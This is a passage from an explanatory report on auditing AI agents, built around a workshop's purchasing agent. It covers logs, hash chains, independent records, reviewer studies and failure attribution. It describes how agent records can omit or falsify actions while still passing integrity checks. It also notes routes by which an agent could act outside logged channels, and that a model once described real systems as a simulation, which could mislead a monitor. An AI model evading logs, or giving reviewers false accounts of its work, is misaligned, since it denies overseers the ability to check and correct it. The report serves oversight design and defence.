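| Exact arguments | What exactly did the agent order? | 30 drums at 160 euros; delivery 400 euros; total 5,200 euros; supplier and delivery address |
| Reasons at the time | On what grounds did it act? | Stock will last five days and usual supplier needs nine; cheapest new quote; 30 drums will last three months |
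| Effects | What changed, and what might need repair? | Bank paid 5,200 euros; supplier confirmed; 30 drums arrived two days later |
| How to undo or contest it | Can anyone still reverse it, and who hears objections? | Returns accepted within three days of the order; objections go to the purchasing manager |

A manager could spot the unclear spending limit, the unchecked express delivery and the reliance on a single month's use from these entries, without asking the agent. The manager could also see that the faulty usage estimate led the agent to reject the usual supplier. The stock that the agent expected to last five days would have lasted ten at the normal rate, and that supplier's standard delivery takes nine. This connection is hard to notice unless the inputs and the agent's reason appear in the same record.

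Recording both what data was available and what the agent opened also helps the firm decide what to fix. If the stock database offered twelve months of figures and the agent requested only one, the firm should change the agent's instructions, but if the database supplied only one month, the firm should fix the database. The return deadline shows how soon someone needs to review the order, since a manager who reviews orders once a week would often be too late to send the drums back.

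The agent has to write down its own reasons, and the reasons it gives may not be the real ones. Other software can supply most of the remaining entries. For example, the payment system records the amount, and the bank records whether the money left the account. These records may still be incomplete.

The table does not answer Brandes's questions about what the order does not establish and what must remain true for it to stand. The record of a routine glove purchase can omit both answers. For a first order from a new supplier, it would be worth adding a line saying that the firm has not approved the supplier for future orders. The versions and inputs also give the firm much of what it needs to rerun the decision, if the developer still offers the same model.

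### Storage, privacy and trade secrets

The inputs take up most of the space. If each of 10,000 actions a day drew on 400 catalogue pages of 50 kilobytes, saving every page every time would take 200 gigabytes a day. The firm could instead store each version of a page once and have the run records point to it. A link to the supplier's website would not be enough, because the supplier may change the page before anyone reviews the order.

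Keeping fewer records saves storage and can also help reviewers, who Cobbe and colleagues warn may be unable to find what matters if they receive too much information. Keeping everything can therefore make a fault almost as hard to find as keeping too little. But firms cannot always tell in advance which orders will matter, and they cannot later add details the software never captured. It therefore makes sense to record the short fields for every action and to delete bulky inputs earlier for cheap, reversible orders than for expensive ones.

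Full records can also harm people who have nothing to do with the review. An agent that searches staff emails to learn why stock ran low might copy a message about somebody's illness into its record. Nian and colleagues accept that detailed records can conflict with data-protection law, which requires organisations to limit the personal data they hold. They suggest redaction, encryption and selective recording, but have not established which methods preserve enough detail for an audit. If careless redaction removes the name of the person who approved an order, a reviewer cannot tell whether that person had the authority to approve it. Replacing the name with "purchasing manager" would partly protect the person's identity and still let the reviewer check. Cobbe and colleagues add that the firm should restrict access to the records and log who opens them.

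Developers may refuse to disclose how their systems work. Cobbe and colleagues mention an Australian who could not find out how an automated system calculated rental subsidies, because the company that owned the system claimed intellectual property in it. ACUS reports that some government agencies handle secret material in their own records by giving the court a list of the documents they have withheld, or by asking to file protected ones under seal. Caputo similarly proposes that agencies state what a supplier will not disclose and why, so that a court can judge whether the secrecy is justified. Under his proposal, the dossier would also set out any rights to audit the supplier.

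A workshop has less bargaining power than a government, but it can ask questions before it signs a contract. Nian and colleagues propose an "Auditability Card" on which developers would state what their system records, which rules an auditor can check, who can be identified as responsible, and what happens if logs go missing. The workshop should also ask for notice whenever the developer changes the model. If the developer refuses, the workshop can give the agent the same set of past purchases every week and record the date its choices first change.

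## How can a reviewer know that the records are true and complete?

A run record for the cutting-fluid order helps a reviewer only if its entries are true, and the reviewer can't confirm that from the record alone. Brandes found that a false record can pass every automatic check. The record also doesn't show whether other orders went unrecorded. Both problems are worse when the software that runs an agent also writes its log, as it usually does.

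### Stating the claim before opening the log

Firms make general claims about their agents, such as "a person approves every external email". Zhao argues that nobody can verify such a claim until someone specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records needed to check the claim and who writes each of them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The method comes from accountancy. Before accountants agree to verify a company's statement, they ask whether the criteria are suitable and whether they can get the evidence, so they would reject a claim like "our agent is safe" without needing to look at the logs.

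The workshop might claim that its agent keeps to its budget. A reviewer could check the more specific claim that every order the agent placed in March cost at most 5,000 euros including delivery, under purchasing policy 7, according to the agent's log and the bank's statements. Settling the wording early also prevents the firm from deciding, after it has seen the figures, that delivery doesn't count.

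The verdict is "supported" if the evidence shows that the records captured every action and that each one complied. It is "contradicted" if the records show even one violation. Otherwise it is "undecidable", and the reviewer names the missing record. Nian and colleagues used similar verdicts for single actions, but a claim about all of an agent's actions also needs evidence that no action is missing from the records.

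### Four emails

Zhao works through an invented case in which a firm's agent summarises documents and emails them. The firm's policy requires a grant for every email that carries an attachment to an outside address. A grant is a permission that names the recipient and the attachment, and a signed-in person must approve it beforehand. The agent keeps its own log, an authorisation server records the grants, and a mail gateway records every email that leaves the firm. The firm claims that all emails with attachments sent to outside addresses in March complied with the policy.

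The three records agree for one email. The server logged a person's approval of the recipient and attachment, and the gateway delivered the approved attachment to the approved recipient four seconds later. This email complied, but the claim about March depends on all the other emails too.

Another email went to a press address. The agent's log contains a confirmation from its chat window but no grant, and the server's log, which is complete for the period, has no grant for the email either. The confirmation shows only that the agent's own interface registered an approval under the user's account. The user may well have wanted the email sent, but the confirmation is not the grant that the policy requires, so this one email contradicts the claim for the whole month.

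For a third email, the agent's log lists no grant, and the firm lost the server's log for that hour while moving its storage. A reviewer would be wrong to report a violation, because a grant may have existed. The verdict is "undecidable", and the lost log is a separate fault that the firm should fix.

The agent's log has a valid signature and lists three emails, but the gateway recorded four from the agent's account. The last one is missing from the log. The agent may have sent it by a route that bypassed the log, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The reviewer cannot tell which happened because the gateway does not record which program sent each email.

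### Why the agent's own log can never be enough

Zhao proves that a log written only by the party under review, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, cannot establish that every action complied. The proof assumes that this party may leave actions out of the log but never invents them. Suppose the log lists two emails, both with valid grants. The agent may have sent only those two, or it may also have sent a third without a grant and left it out. The log is identical in both cases, but every action complied only in the first.

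A reviewer who has only the log must reach the same verdict whether or not the third email exists. "Supported" would be wrong if it does, and "contradicted" would be wrong if it doesn't, so the only safe verdict is "undecidable". The same is true of any log that shows no violation, however long, because a violation could always have gone unlogged.

Approvals raise the same problem. If only the agent records them, its log would look the same even if nobody had approved anything. Even an independent record can't show that a person approved everything the policy requires if it leaves out one of the required details, such as the quantity.

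Refuting a claim takes much less evidence than confirming it, so a reviewer with patchy records can show that a firm's claim is false but not that it is true. If the records show that the agent sent an email, and a complete list of grants contains none for it, then the claim that every action was authorized is false, whatever the missing records contain.

Some refutations depend on the assumption that the agent's log never contains invented actions. The gateway shows that the press email left the firm, but only the agent's log shows that the agent sent it. A firm has little reason to invent evidence against itself, but faulty software might log an email it never sent. Dropping the assumption would weaken some refutations and would not make the log any better at supporting a claim. Zhao has not tested the method on a working agent.

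### What signatures and hash chains prove

Developers often answer doubts about their records with tamper-evident logs, which rely on hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a piece of data, and it changes if the data changes. In a hash chain, each entry contains the fingerprint of the entry before it. If someone changes entry 40 from 3,000 drums to 30, it no longer matches the fingerprint stored in entry 41. A digital signature shows that the holder of a particular key signed the entries. These techniques help show that nobody has changed the log since the software wrote it, but not that the entries were true when written.

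Even as a defence against later changes, a simple chain doesn't protect its final entry, because no later entry holds that entry's fingerprint. *Bounded Loops* (2026) points out that the final entry is also the most tempting one to change, because it records whether the run passed or failed. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes tests in which researchers edited or deleted entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000 events. The chain exposed nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions, missing only the changes to the final entry. Storing a separate set of fingerprints for each batch of entries exposed those changes too.

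Whoever controls the whole log can alter it and still leave a valid chain. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a biosecurity screening system for AI agents, explains that an administrator could rewrite the log from any point and recompute all the later fingerprints. The administrator could also cut off the end, since a shortened chain is still valid. A dishonest firm might keep two valid versions and show one to its insurer and the other to a regulator.

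The defence is to regularly give the latest fingerprint to someone outside the firm. *Agent Flight Recorder* caught every forked log by comparing it with a fingerprint held elsewhere, and *NovaFabric* (2026) has several independent witnesses sign each checkpoint. An outside checkpoint exposes later changes to the entries it covers, but not an order that never entered the log, so Zhao's proof still applies.

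### False records with valid seals

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a hash chain can expose false records written by the harness, the software that calls tools on a model's behalf and records the run. The researchers added a hash chain to one coding agent's harness. In 14 runs they made the harness leave the model's reply out of the record, and in another 14 they made it add a sentence the model never wrote. The hash chain verified all 28 records, but a log the researchers kept outside the harness showed that all 28 were false.

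The researchers planted these faults, so the result shows what a hash chain can miss but not how often real records are wrong. But they also found gaps they had not planted. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent several at once, the harness rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. In 19 of 28 runs with one model, replies went missing for this or one other reason, yet the records looked complete. Across 365 unaltered records from five harnesses, the researchers found 33 that would mislead a reader, nearly all from SWE-agent.

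In all 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined, only the harness writes the record. Thirteen keep nothing that would help an outsider check the record, and the other three keep only a log that the harness also writes.

Reading a record carefully is a poor substitute for checking it against a second record. Dai and colleagues altered one detail in each of 115 records and showed the altered and original versions separately to AI models and people. One model flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals. Another flagged 85% of the altered records, but also 42% of the originals. Three people from a group of twenty read each record, and the majority verdict flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the originals. The researchers had selected alterations that were hard to spot, so cruder ones might be easier to notice. The models were much better at working out what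 had been wrong with the code, which the best one did in 91% of runs. A reviewer can therefore understand a record well and still not notice that it is false.

### People adjust records too

Some of an agent's records depend on people, who may have reasons to distort them. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 100 people in 21 countries who worked with algorithmic systems. Twenty-three said employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping. One described colleagues "performing mass changes to information" to meet their performance targets, then reversing the changes after the audit.

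Chappidi and colleagues warn that staff may also time entries to their advantage, describe events favourably or falsify records. The survey does not show how common any of this is, because respondents volunteered examples and nobody checked them. Some of the evasion came from people who struggled with the technology. But of the 58 respondents who said record-keeping had changed their organisation, 50 called the changes positive.

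An outside checkpoint would help against a temporary change of this kind. If an auditor held a fingerprint of the data from the month before, the altered version would not match it. The checkpoint would not help if staff had entered false figures from the start.

### When courts trusted the computer

The British Post Office used faulty accounting software called Horizon in its branches. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), courts reportedly convicted more than 900 subpostmasters, who ran local branches, of theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015 based on Horizon's figures. An Act of Parliament quashed the convictions in May 2024.

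Courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. Until 2000, anyone relying on computer evidence had to show that the system worked properly, but Parliament repealed that rule, as Gazette.ie's *PO scandal sparks review of computer rules* recounts. The party challenging the evidence must now show that the software may have been faulty. EWI's *Lost in translation*, published by a body for expert witnesses, explains that the burden then shifts to the party relying on the evidence. Defendants can find it hard to show a possible fault when the other side controls the system.

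BCS, the professional body for computing, quotes the Ministry of Justice's view that the injustices came instead from "deliberate failures to properly interrogate and disclose evidence", which prevented postmasters from challenging Horizon. But the presumption makes such failures more damaging, because a defendant who cannot see the evidence of a fault cannot rebut the presumption. The ministry also worries that requiring proof that every computer worked properly would slow down trials.

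Reform has been slow. The ministry asked for views in January 2025, in *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), but has published no outcome. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records a proposal in the House of Lords in February 2026 to restore the old rule. In March, Baroness Chakrabarti proposed a milder version, which would have removed the presumption but let courts accept computer evidence that nobody challenged. Lord Arbuthnot told the House that French courts require proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, and that trials there had not stopped as a result. According to Parallel Parliament, Chakrabarti withdrew the proposal after discussions with the minister. Arbuthnot had the impression that the minister would instead change the rules of criminal procedure, which would leave the presumption in place. *The Criminal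 Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), most of which took effect in October, did not change the procedure rules on expert and hearsay evidence.

Horizon was not an AI agent, but the case shows the danger of treating the output of one party's software as reliable evidence. A tamper-evident log would not have solved the problem, because it would have preserved the wrong figures. A firm that reviews an agent can be more cautious than the courts were and treat the agent's log as unconfirmed until another record matches it, especially before blaming an employee or a supplier for a discrepancy.

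### A second writer for each consequential action

Zhao recommends routing every consequential kind of action through a component the agent does not control, and having that component write its own record. This is an independent record, meaning one written by a component or party that neither the agent nor its operating team controls. A firm often has suitable records already. The table gives some examples for the workshop.

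| Action | Possible second writer | What its record would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Paying a supplier | The bank | What the firm bought, and why |
| Placing an order | The supplier | Orders placed with other suppliers |
| Sending an email | The mail gateway | Messages sent through another service |
| Obtaining approval | The authorisation server | What the approver understood |
| Changing a stock figure | A database log kept by another team | Whether the figure matches the shelves |

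The firm then checks each bank payment against the agent's log and each logged order against the bank's record. Suppose the log lists 212 paid orders in March and the bank shows 214 payments. The two extra payments may be for orders missing from the log. A logged order without a payment may have failed or never existed. If the office manager pays from the same account, the reviewer cannot tell who made the extra payments, so the agent should have its own payment card.

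Dai and colleagues tested a similar comparison. Their outside log recorded the messages between the harness and the model, the programs that ran, and the files that changed. Software compared this log with the harness's record, using rules the researchers had fixed before the runs. The software caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records, though it found real omissions by SWE-agent in 15 of those 84.

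A second record's usefulness depends on where it is made. In another 14 runs, the researchers made the harness change any failed test result to a pass before sending it to the model. The log of messages then contained the same false result as the harness's record. But the log of programs had separately recorded whether the test succeeded, and it revealed the false result in all 11 runs where a test had failed. For the workshop, this favours the bank's own records of a payment over a log of what the agent's software sent to the model about it.

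The extra records took up at least 1.08 times as much space as the originals, and 2.78 times as much in the form the researchers stored them. Someone also has to write comparison rules for each record format, and poor rules waste reviewers' time. In an earlier test, the rules initially flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records. The researchers reduced that to one by adding exceptions, but they wrote some of the exceptions after seeing the records. All the runs were coding tasks of at most seven minutes, so the error rates may be quite different for an agent that works for days.

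A second record also creates another copy of private information, so Zhao advises keeping only the fields needed for the verdict. For instance, the mail gateway can store an attachment's fingerprint instead of the document, which is enough to check that the agent sent the file a person approved.

In a small firm, the same employee may run both the agent and the mail gateway, and could alter both logs. Records held by the bank, the supplier or the model's developer are then stronger evidence. Dai and colleagues retrieved one developer's copies of 708 model calls, and all of them matched the researchers' own log. A firm that wants to rely on such copies needs to arrange access to them before a dispute begins.

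A second writer also cannot record an action that never reaches it. If the purchasing agent can open an account with an online shop and buy on credit, neither the bank's statement nor the usual suppliers' records will show the order when it is placed. The firm has to close such routes before it can treat the bank's record as complete. Dai and colleagues did this in their strictest test by confining each run to a network whose only exit passed through the outside log.

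## Can human reviewers find the errors in an agent's work?

A complete and accurate record does not help a reviewer who cannot find the error in it, and agents' records are long. Passi and Singh describe a test of Magentic-One, a system in which one agent plans and four others write code, run it, read files and browse the web. Researchers asked it which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages to answer this trivia question, producing a log of 7,230 words. A person reading 240 words a minute would need half an hour to finish it, and might still not know why the agents chose a particular tool or changed their approach. *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025), the source of the log, presents a viewer that summarizes long conversations for developers and lets them rerun the agents from an earlier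 message.

Checking only an agent's answer is quicker than checking its steps, but it would have missed the error in Passi and Singh's laboratory, where an agent used one fruit fly to represent the whole group. The scientists caught that shortcut by checking the agent's steps against the laboratory's rule, "compute per fly, then average".

Their lead researcher also described an error that is harder to see. Python numbers items from zero, while MATLAB, another programming language, numbers them from one. An agent that moves data between the two can attach every label to the wrong video frame. The code still runs and the graph looks plausible, so a reviewer would notice only by comparing individual labels with the video.

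### Wrong answers that look reasonable

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people checking an agent that operates a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all from a large technology company. One task in the first study was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent could not find the child's price and estimated it. Three participants noticed this, but none of them reached the correct answer.

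In the second study, participants judged finished runs using different summaries. They recognised 39% of wrong answers when the summary was a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when it was a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between summaries, which may explain part of the gap. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. The fruit-fly scientists also examined the process, but they checked it against a specific rule instead of asking whether it made sense overall.

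The third study linked the checklist to the full log. Participants judged 77% of answers correctly, compared with 73% using the ordinary log, but with only 12 people that difference is too small to mean much. They found errors faster, in 230 seconds instead of 271. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 on a seven-point scale, up from 3.6. The checklist may have misled them, because the researchers based it on the agent's own account and ticked any requirement the agent wrongly said it had met.

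Summaries based on independent checks may work better. *Self-Regression-Test* (2026) collected 1,080 judgments from 18 software-engineering students on whether updates to an agent had preserved its earlier behaviour. The students saw only the changed text for some judgments, and for others they also saw three raw logs or the results of automatic checks. The checks reduced the gap between the students' confidence and their accuracy from 19 to 8 percentage points.

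Programmers have similar trouble with finished code. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers each did six short tasks with a coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code had a defect that the supplied tests did not catch. The researchers had warned participants that the tests covered only basic functions, but they fixed just 28 of the 71 defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, though these groups had only seven and six members. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

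Professionals also over-rely on tests. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, an interview study of 17 experienced developers, reports that their shortcuts included treating test results as a guarantee that code is correct.

A reviewer who recognises 60% of the workshop agent's faulty actions would therefore do better than most of these participants. Participants using the ordinary log in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' last study took nearly four minutes per answer. At that pace, a reviewer would need about 40 eight-hour days to check the 5,000 random actions required for a 95% chance of finding one of the agent's rare faults. Routine orders with short records would take less time to check.

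### Which step caused the failure?

A firm that knows an order was wrong still has to find out what to correct. Researchers test whether AI models can find the cause from logs of failed runs. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a test with 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. The model must name the decisive error, the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Three experts each spent 23 to 31 hours labelling the failures and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. The best AI method named the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2% of the time.

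Newer models do better. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 126 of the same failures. GPT-5.5 named the decisive step in 45% of them, and repeated runs of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 scored between 45% and 50%. Random guessing scored 12%. These figures exaggerate the progress somewhat because they leave out the 58 failures of a hand-built system, on which the best method of 2025 had located only about 9% of the decisive steps.

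Errors are harder to find in longer runs. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng et al., 2026) collected 1,140 failed runs that averaged 156 steps. Typically, another 48 steps followed the original error. In one run, an agent planning a trip mistook a nightly hotel price for the price of two nights, and later checks corrected a different part of the budget but not this error. The best existing method found the exact step where the original error occurred in 13.2% of runs. The researchers' own method, which also checks whether an error was already present in an earlier instruction, found it in 24.1%. On a smaller set of 200 runs, its best score with any model was 31.5%.

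These scores depend on human labels, and people often disagree about the cause. When two annotators independently examined the same *LongRCA Bench* run, they chose the same step 40.3% of the time, and their choices were more than 20 steps apart 38.1% of the time. Experts then settled the disagreements. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) found much better agreement, with scores of 0.91 for runs averaging 29 steps and 0.67 for coding runs averaging 120, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

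*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that a failure often has several defensible explanations. If the purchasing agent buys filters that do not fit, the cause could be an outdated machine list or the agent's failure to match part numbers. Correcting either could have prevented the purchase, so a reviewer who records both gives the firm more useful information than one who has to choose a single cause.

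Some very high scores for finding errors are misleading. *ReCast* (2026) describes a larger benchmark, Who&When Pro, whose makers planted an error in each of thousands of successful runs and kept the runs that then failed. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) says there is little room left to improve at locating errors in the benchmark's single-agent runs. But *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) found that in one group of 311 runs, the agent's written reasoning almost always stopped at the planted error, so a rule that picked the last step with any reasoning was right 99.7% of the time. GPT-4.1 scored 59% by reading the log. Models trained on the benchmark's answers scored nearly 100%, but lost between 31 and 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added ordinary reasoning after the error. On 55 failures from another benchmark, where the errors had not been planted, the best general-purpose models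 found the first faulty turn 54.5% of the time.

*CatchBench* also tests how early software can tell that a run will fail. It scores each detector by the chance that it rates a random failed run as more suspicious than a random successful one, so 50% is no better than guessing. On 376 coding runs, a detector that used only the size of the run scored 79% a quarter of the way through, because failed runs tended to be shorter. On 660 customer-service runs, the best detector averaged 64.5% during the run, and the best score with the complete log was 66.5%, so waiting for the whole record added little. Zhao and colleagues point out that a weak score does not show whether the record lacked the evidence or the detector failed to use it.

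### What reviewers know when they judge

A later reviewer sees what the agent chose, and often how the choice turned out. Both can distort the reviewer's judgment.

Automation bias is a tendency to accept what an automated system suggests even when other evidence contradicts it. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared people in a simulated flight task with and without a computer aid that was usually right. People with the aid missed more events when it failed to alert them, and they sometimes followed its wrong advice even though accurate instruments contradicted it. Mitchell and colleagues describe a related problem, anchoring, in which people agree with an AI system's decision more often if they see it before forming their own view.

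Hindsight bias makes an event seem more predictable once people know that it happened. Kamin and Rachlinski tested this in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995). They asked some participants whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding, and others whether a city that had flooded was negligent for not paying for it. Three-quarters of the first group thought a flood too unlikely to justify the cost, but a majority of the second group found the city negligent. A procedure meant to reduce the bias made no significant difference.

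Outcome bias means judging the quality of a decision by its result. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), Baron and Hershey gave students descriptions of medical decisions and gambles, including everything the decision-maker had known. The students rated the same reasoning as better when things turned out well, even though those who were asked said outcomes should not count. A manager could similarly blame the purchasing agent for a sound order because the supplier unexpectedly went bankrupt, or overlook a careless order because the parts happened to fit.

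Trying to correct for hindsight may not work, so a firm could withhold the outcome until the reviewer has recorded a verdict. For a large order, the manager would first see the stock figures and quotes and write down what they would have bought. They would then see the agent's choice and reasons and judge them. This procedure follows from the experiments, but none of them tested it on people reviewing AI agents.

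Governments often rely on human oversight without checking whether people can do it. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people generally cannot do what the policies expect. Green also argued that the policies help to legitimise faulty algorithms, because a human overseer makes them appear safe. Green proposed requiring agencies to produce evidence that their form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. Firms that rely on after-the-fact review could adopt the same requirement.

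### Testing reviewers with planted errors

One way to measure how well reviewers find errors is to plant known errors among the records and count how many they detect. *EduPanel* (2026) did this with experts who checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. The experts detected larger errors more often, which a single detection rate would not have shown. They detected 29% of ratings that were wrong by two points, 41% of those wrong by three, and 55% of those wrong by four.

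The workshop could add 50 invented faulty orders to the review queue without sending them to the payment system. If the manager found 30, the estimated detection rate would be 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 46% to 74%. The workshop should also check which kinds of error the manager missed. If the manager caught every wrong quantity but no split orders, more practice at reading invoices one by one would not help the manager find the split orders.

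Planted errors can be unrealistic. A reviewer might recognise an invented supplier's name, much as Xu and Gao's trained models detected where the reasoning stopped. Zhao and colleagues set conditions that planted faults must meet to count as evidence, including that no simple rule can detect them. Their own planted faults did not qualify. A firm can reduce the problem by planting real mistakes from earlier months.

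Telling reviewers what they missed may also improve their work. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants saw their results halfway through, and the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%, though practice may explain some of the improvement. Any extra alertness may fade quickly. Participants fixed 50% of the hidden defects that came immediately after a task with an obvious failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. That comparison involved just 18 people, and having seen an obvious failure earlier made no overall difference.

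### Choosing orders and asking narrower questions

Reviewers find more faults if they look where faults are common. Of the workshop agent's 10,000 daily actions, 106 involve a new supplier, including six of the ten faulty ones. A reviewer who recognises 60% of faults would find 3.6 a day on average by checking all 106. The same reviewer would find about one fault every 16 days by checking 106 randomly chosen actions a day.

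But a reviewer who looked only at new suppliers would never find the other four daily faults. Also checking 94 random actions from familiar suppliers would uncover one of them about every six weeks. That is few faults for the time spent, but without the random checks the firm would not learn that its rule for choosing risky orders misses some kinds of fault.

The questions that reviewers answer also matter. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) asked two people to judge from logs whether an agent had really verified its work, and their agreement was only 0.29 on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect). In *SecondChance* (2026), two researchers and an AI system agreed on all 60 answers about ten conversations in which an agent had to correct an error. They had the full conversation, the tool results and the agent's policy, and answered narrow questions such as whether the user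 had explicitly agreed to the correction. They judged each action by what the agent knew at the time, and could answer "Unsure". Ten cases are too few to estimate a general rate, but the method is easy to copy. For example, it is better to ask reviewers whether the agent opened the express delivery page than whether it researched the order properly.

### When an AI system reads the logs first

An AI system can screen every log and pass the suspicious ones to a person. This helps more when the system catches more faults and raises fewer false alarms. In Dai and colleagues' test on falsified records, one model caught 49% with a false-alarm rate of 5%, and another caught 85% with a false-alarm rate of 42%. If screens with the same accuracy checked the workshop agent's 10,000 daily actions, the first would flag about 504, including about five of the ten faults. A reviewer who recognised 60% of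 those faults would find about three. The same reviewer would find fewer than one a day, on average, by checking 1,000 random actions. The second screen would flag about 4,200 actions, which is probably more than the reviewer could read.

The first screen still keeps half the faults from reaching a person, and some kinds of fault may never reach one. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) reports that models given a particular task omit safety-critical signals they would otherwise mention. A screen told to look for overspending might fail to flag a cheap order for a dangerous solvent. Screens can also be misled by the agent's account, as Anthropic's monitor would have been when Claude Mythos 5 described real systems as a simulation.

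People and AI systems may notice different errors. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes a person and several agents running experiments together. The agents often diagnosed problems from code and logs, while the person checked whether the results made physical sense. The person detected only 12% to 26% of the errors made by one group of the agents, so the person's check could supplement the agents' checks but not replace them.

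Whether a person is still reviewing the agent depends on what they examine. A manager who checks the quotes, payment and delivery terms for a flagged order, and is free to reject the screen's finding, is reviewing the agent's decision, while one who reads "no problems found in 9,496 actions" and signs it is reviewing only the screen's report. A manager who opens only the step that the screen flags is reviewing part of the agent's work, and often the wrong part, because even on fairly short runs the best models identify the decisive step only about half the time. A better screen would suggest several possible steps and link each to the original records.

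The manager also needs to know what the screen misses, but checking a sample of the actions it passed is slow. If a reviewer who recognises 60% of faults checks 300 of these actions and finds no faults, up to about 1.7% of the passed actions could still be faulty, which is far above the agent's overall fault rate of 0.1%. The firm can measure the misses faster by planting errors before the screening. If the screen flags 40 of 50 planted errors and the manager recognises 24 of those, the manager catches 60% of the errors that reach him or her, but the whole review catches only 48% of those planted.

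## Who starts a review, and who carries it out?

Planted errors measure how well a reviewer searches, but someone has to start the review. A court reviews a decision only after someone sues, and that person must first learn of it, show a right to sue (standing, in American law) and file in time. So a firm that borrows its standards of review from the courts still needs its own way of choosing which of an agent's actions to examine.

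### Police patrols and fire alarms

The political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz named the two basic options in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984). In "police patrol" oversight, Congress looks for violations on its own initiative by examining a sample of an agency's actions. In "fire alarm" oversight, it sets up procedures that let citizens and interest groups check an agency's decisions, complain and seek a remedy from the agency, the courts or Congress.

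Other scholars had accused Congress of neglecting oversight because it patrolled so little. McCubbins and Schwartz replied that members of Congress sensibly preferred alarms. A patrol spends much of its time on conduct that bothers nobody and still misses violations outside its sample. Complaints direct members to the problems that voters care about, and the people who complain do much of the work of finding those problems. But alarms work only if the people harmed can tell that something has gone wrong. Trade associations and campaign groups pay staff to watch government agencies, while hardly anyone outside the workshop watches its purchasing agent.

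### Which harms would set off an alarm?

A mechanic who unpacks filters that do not fit will probably tell the manager the same day. But a supplier cannot complain about losing an order it never heard of, and if the agent pays 8% too much for gloves, the only outsider who knows the price is the seller, who has no reason to object.

Some harms are spread too thinly for anyone to complain. Suppose the agent asks 500 suppliers for quotes it does not need, and each spends ten minutes replying. Together they lose about 83 hours, but few would write a letter about ten minutes. Other harms, such as pollution from a fluid that is hard to dispose of safely, fall on nobody in particular.

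Even people who suffer a clear loss often do not complain. Suppose half of the suppliers whose orders the agent wrongly cancels realise they have a claim, 40% of those find someone to complain to, and half of those think 2,000 euros is worth the trouble. Then only one in ten complains (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5), too few for the threat of liability to make the firm more careful.

Rules on who has standing to sue exclude more cases. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit-reporting company used software that compared only people's names with a government list of suspected terrorists and other criminals. It wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches. The US Supreme Court held that only the 1,853 whose reports had gone to other businesses could claim damages for the error, because the others had suffered no concrete harm. The other 6,332 files contained the same error, and anyone trying to correct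 the software would want to know about all of them.

Haim (2024), in *The Administrative State and Artificial Intelligence*, similarly criticizes judicial review of government algorithms as sporadic and argues that its focus on individual errors can miss system-wide faults. Haim adds that some government conduct, such as the choice of whom to investigate, largely escapes review. For example, a factory owner will not sue because an agency's software wrongly left the factory off the inspection list.

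Complaints can also mislead a reviewer about which faults matter. The workshop's usual supplier may object whenever the agent buys elsewhere, even when the agent chose well. If the manager changed the agent's instructions after every complaint, the agent would favour the suppliers that complain most.

### What a person needs in order to complain

Before people can ask for a review, they need to know that an agent acted and that its action affected them. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a law that allowed secret surveillance of foreigners' communications. The Supreme Court dismissed the case five to four because the challengers could not show that the government would intercept their own conversations. The programme's secrecy made this almost impossible to show.

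When a public body awards a large contract, European procurement law requires it to tell losing bidders why they lost, then usually to wait at least ten days before signing so that they can challenge the choice. It must normally also advertise the contract beforehand, which gives firms it has never heard of a chance to bid. The workshop's orders are private and far too small for these rules, but its agent could email a one-line reason to each supplier whose quote it rejected. To reach suppliers the agent never contacted, the workshop would have to publish what it buys. When a high-risk system listed in Annex III of the EU AI Act is used for decisions about people, Article 26 will require the deployer to tell those people that they are subject to it.

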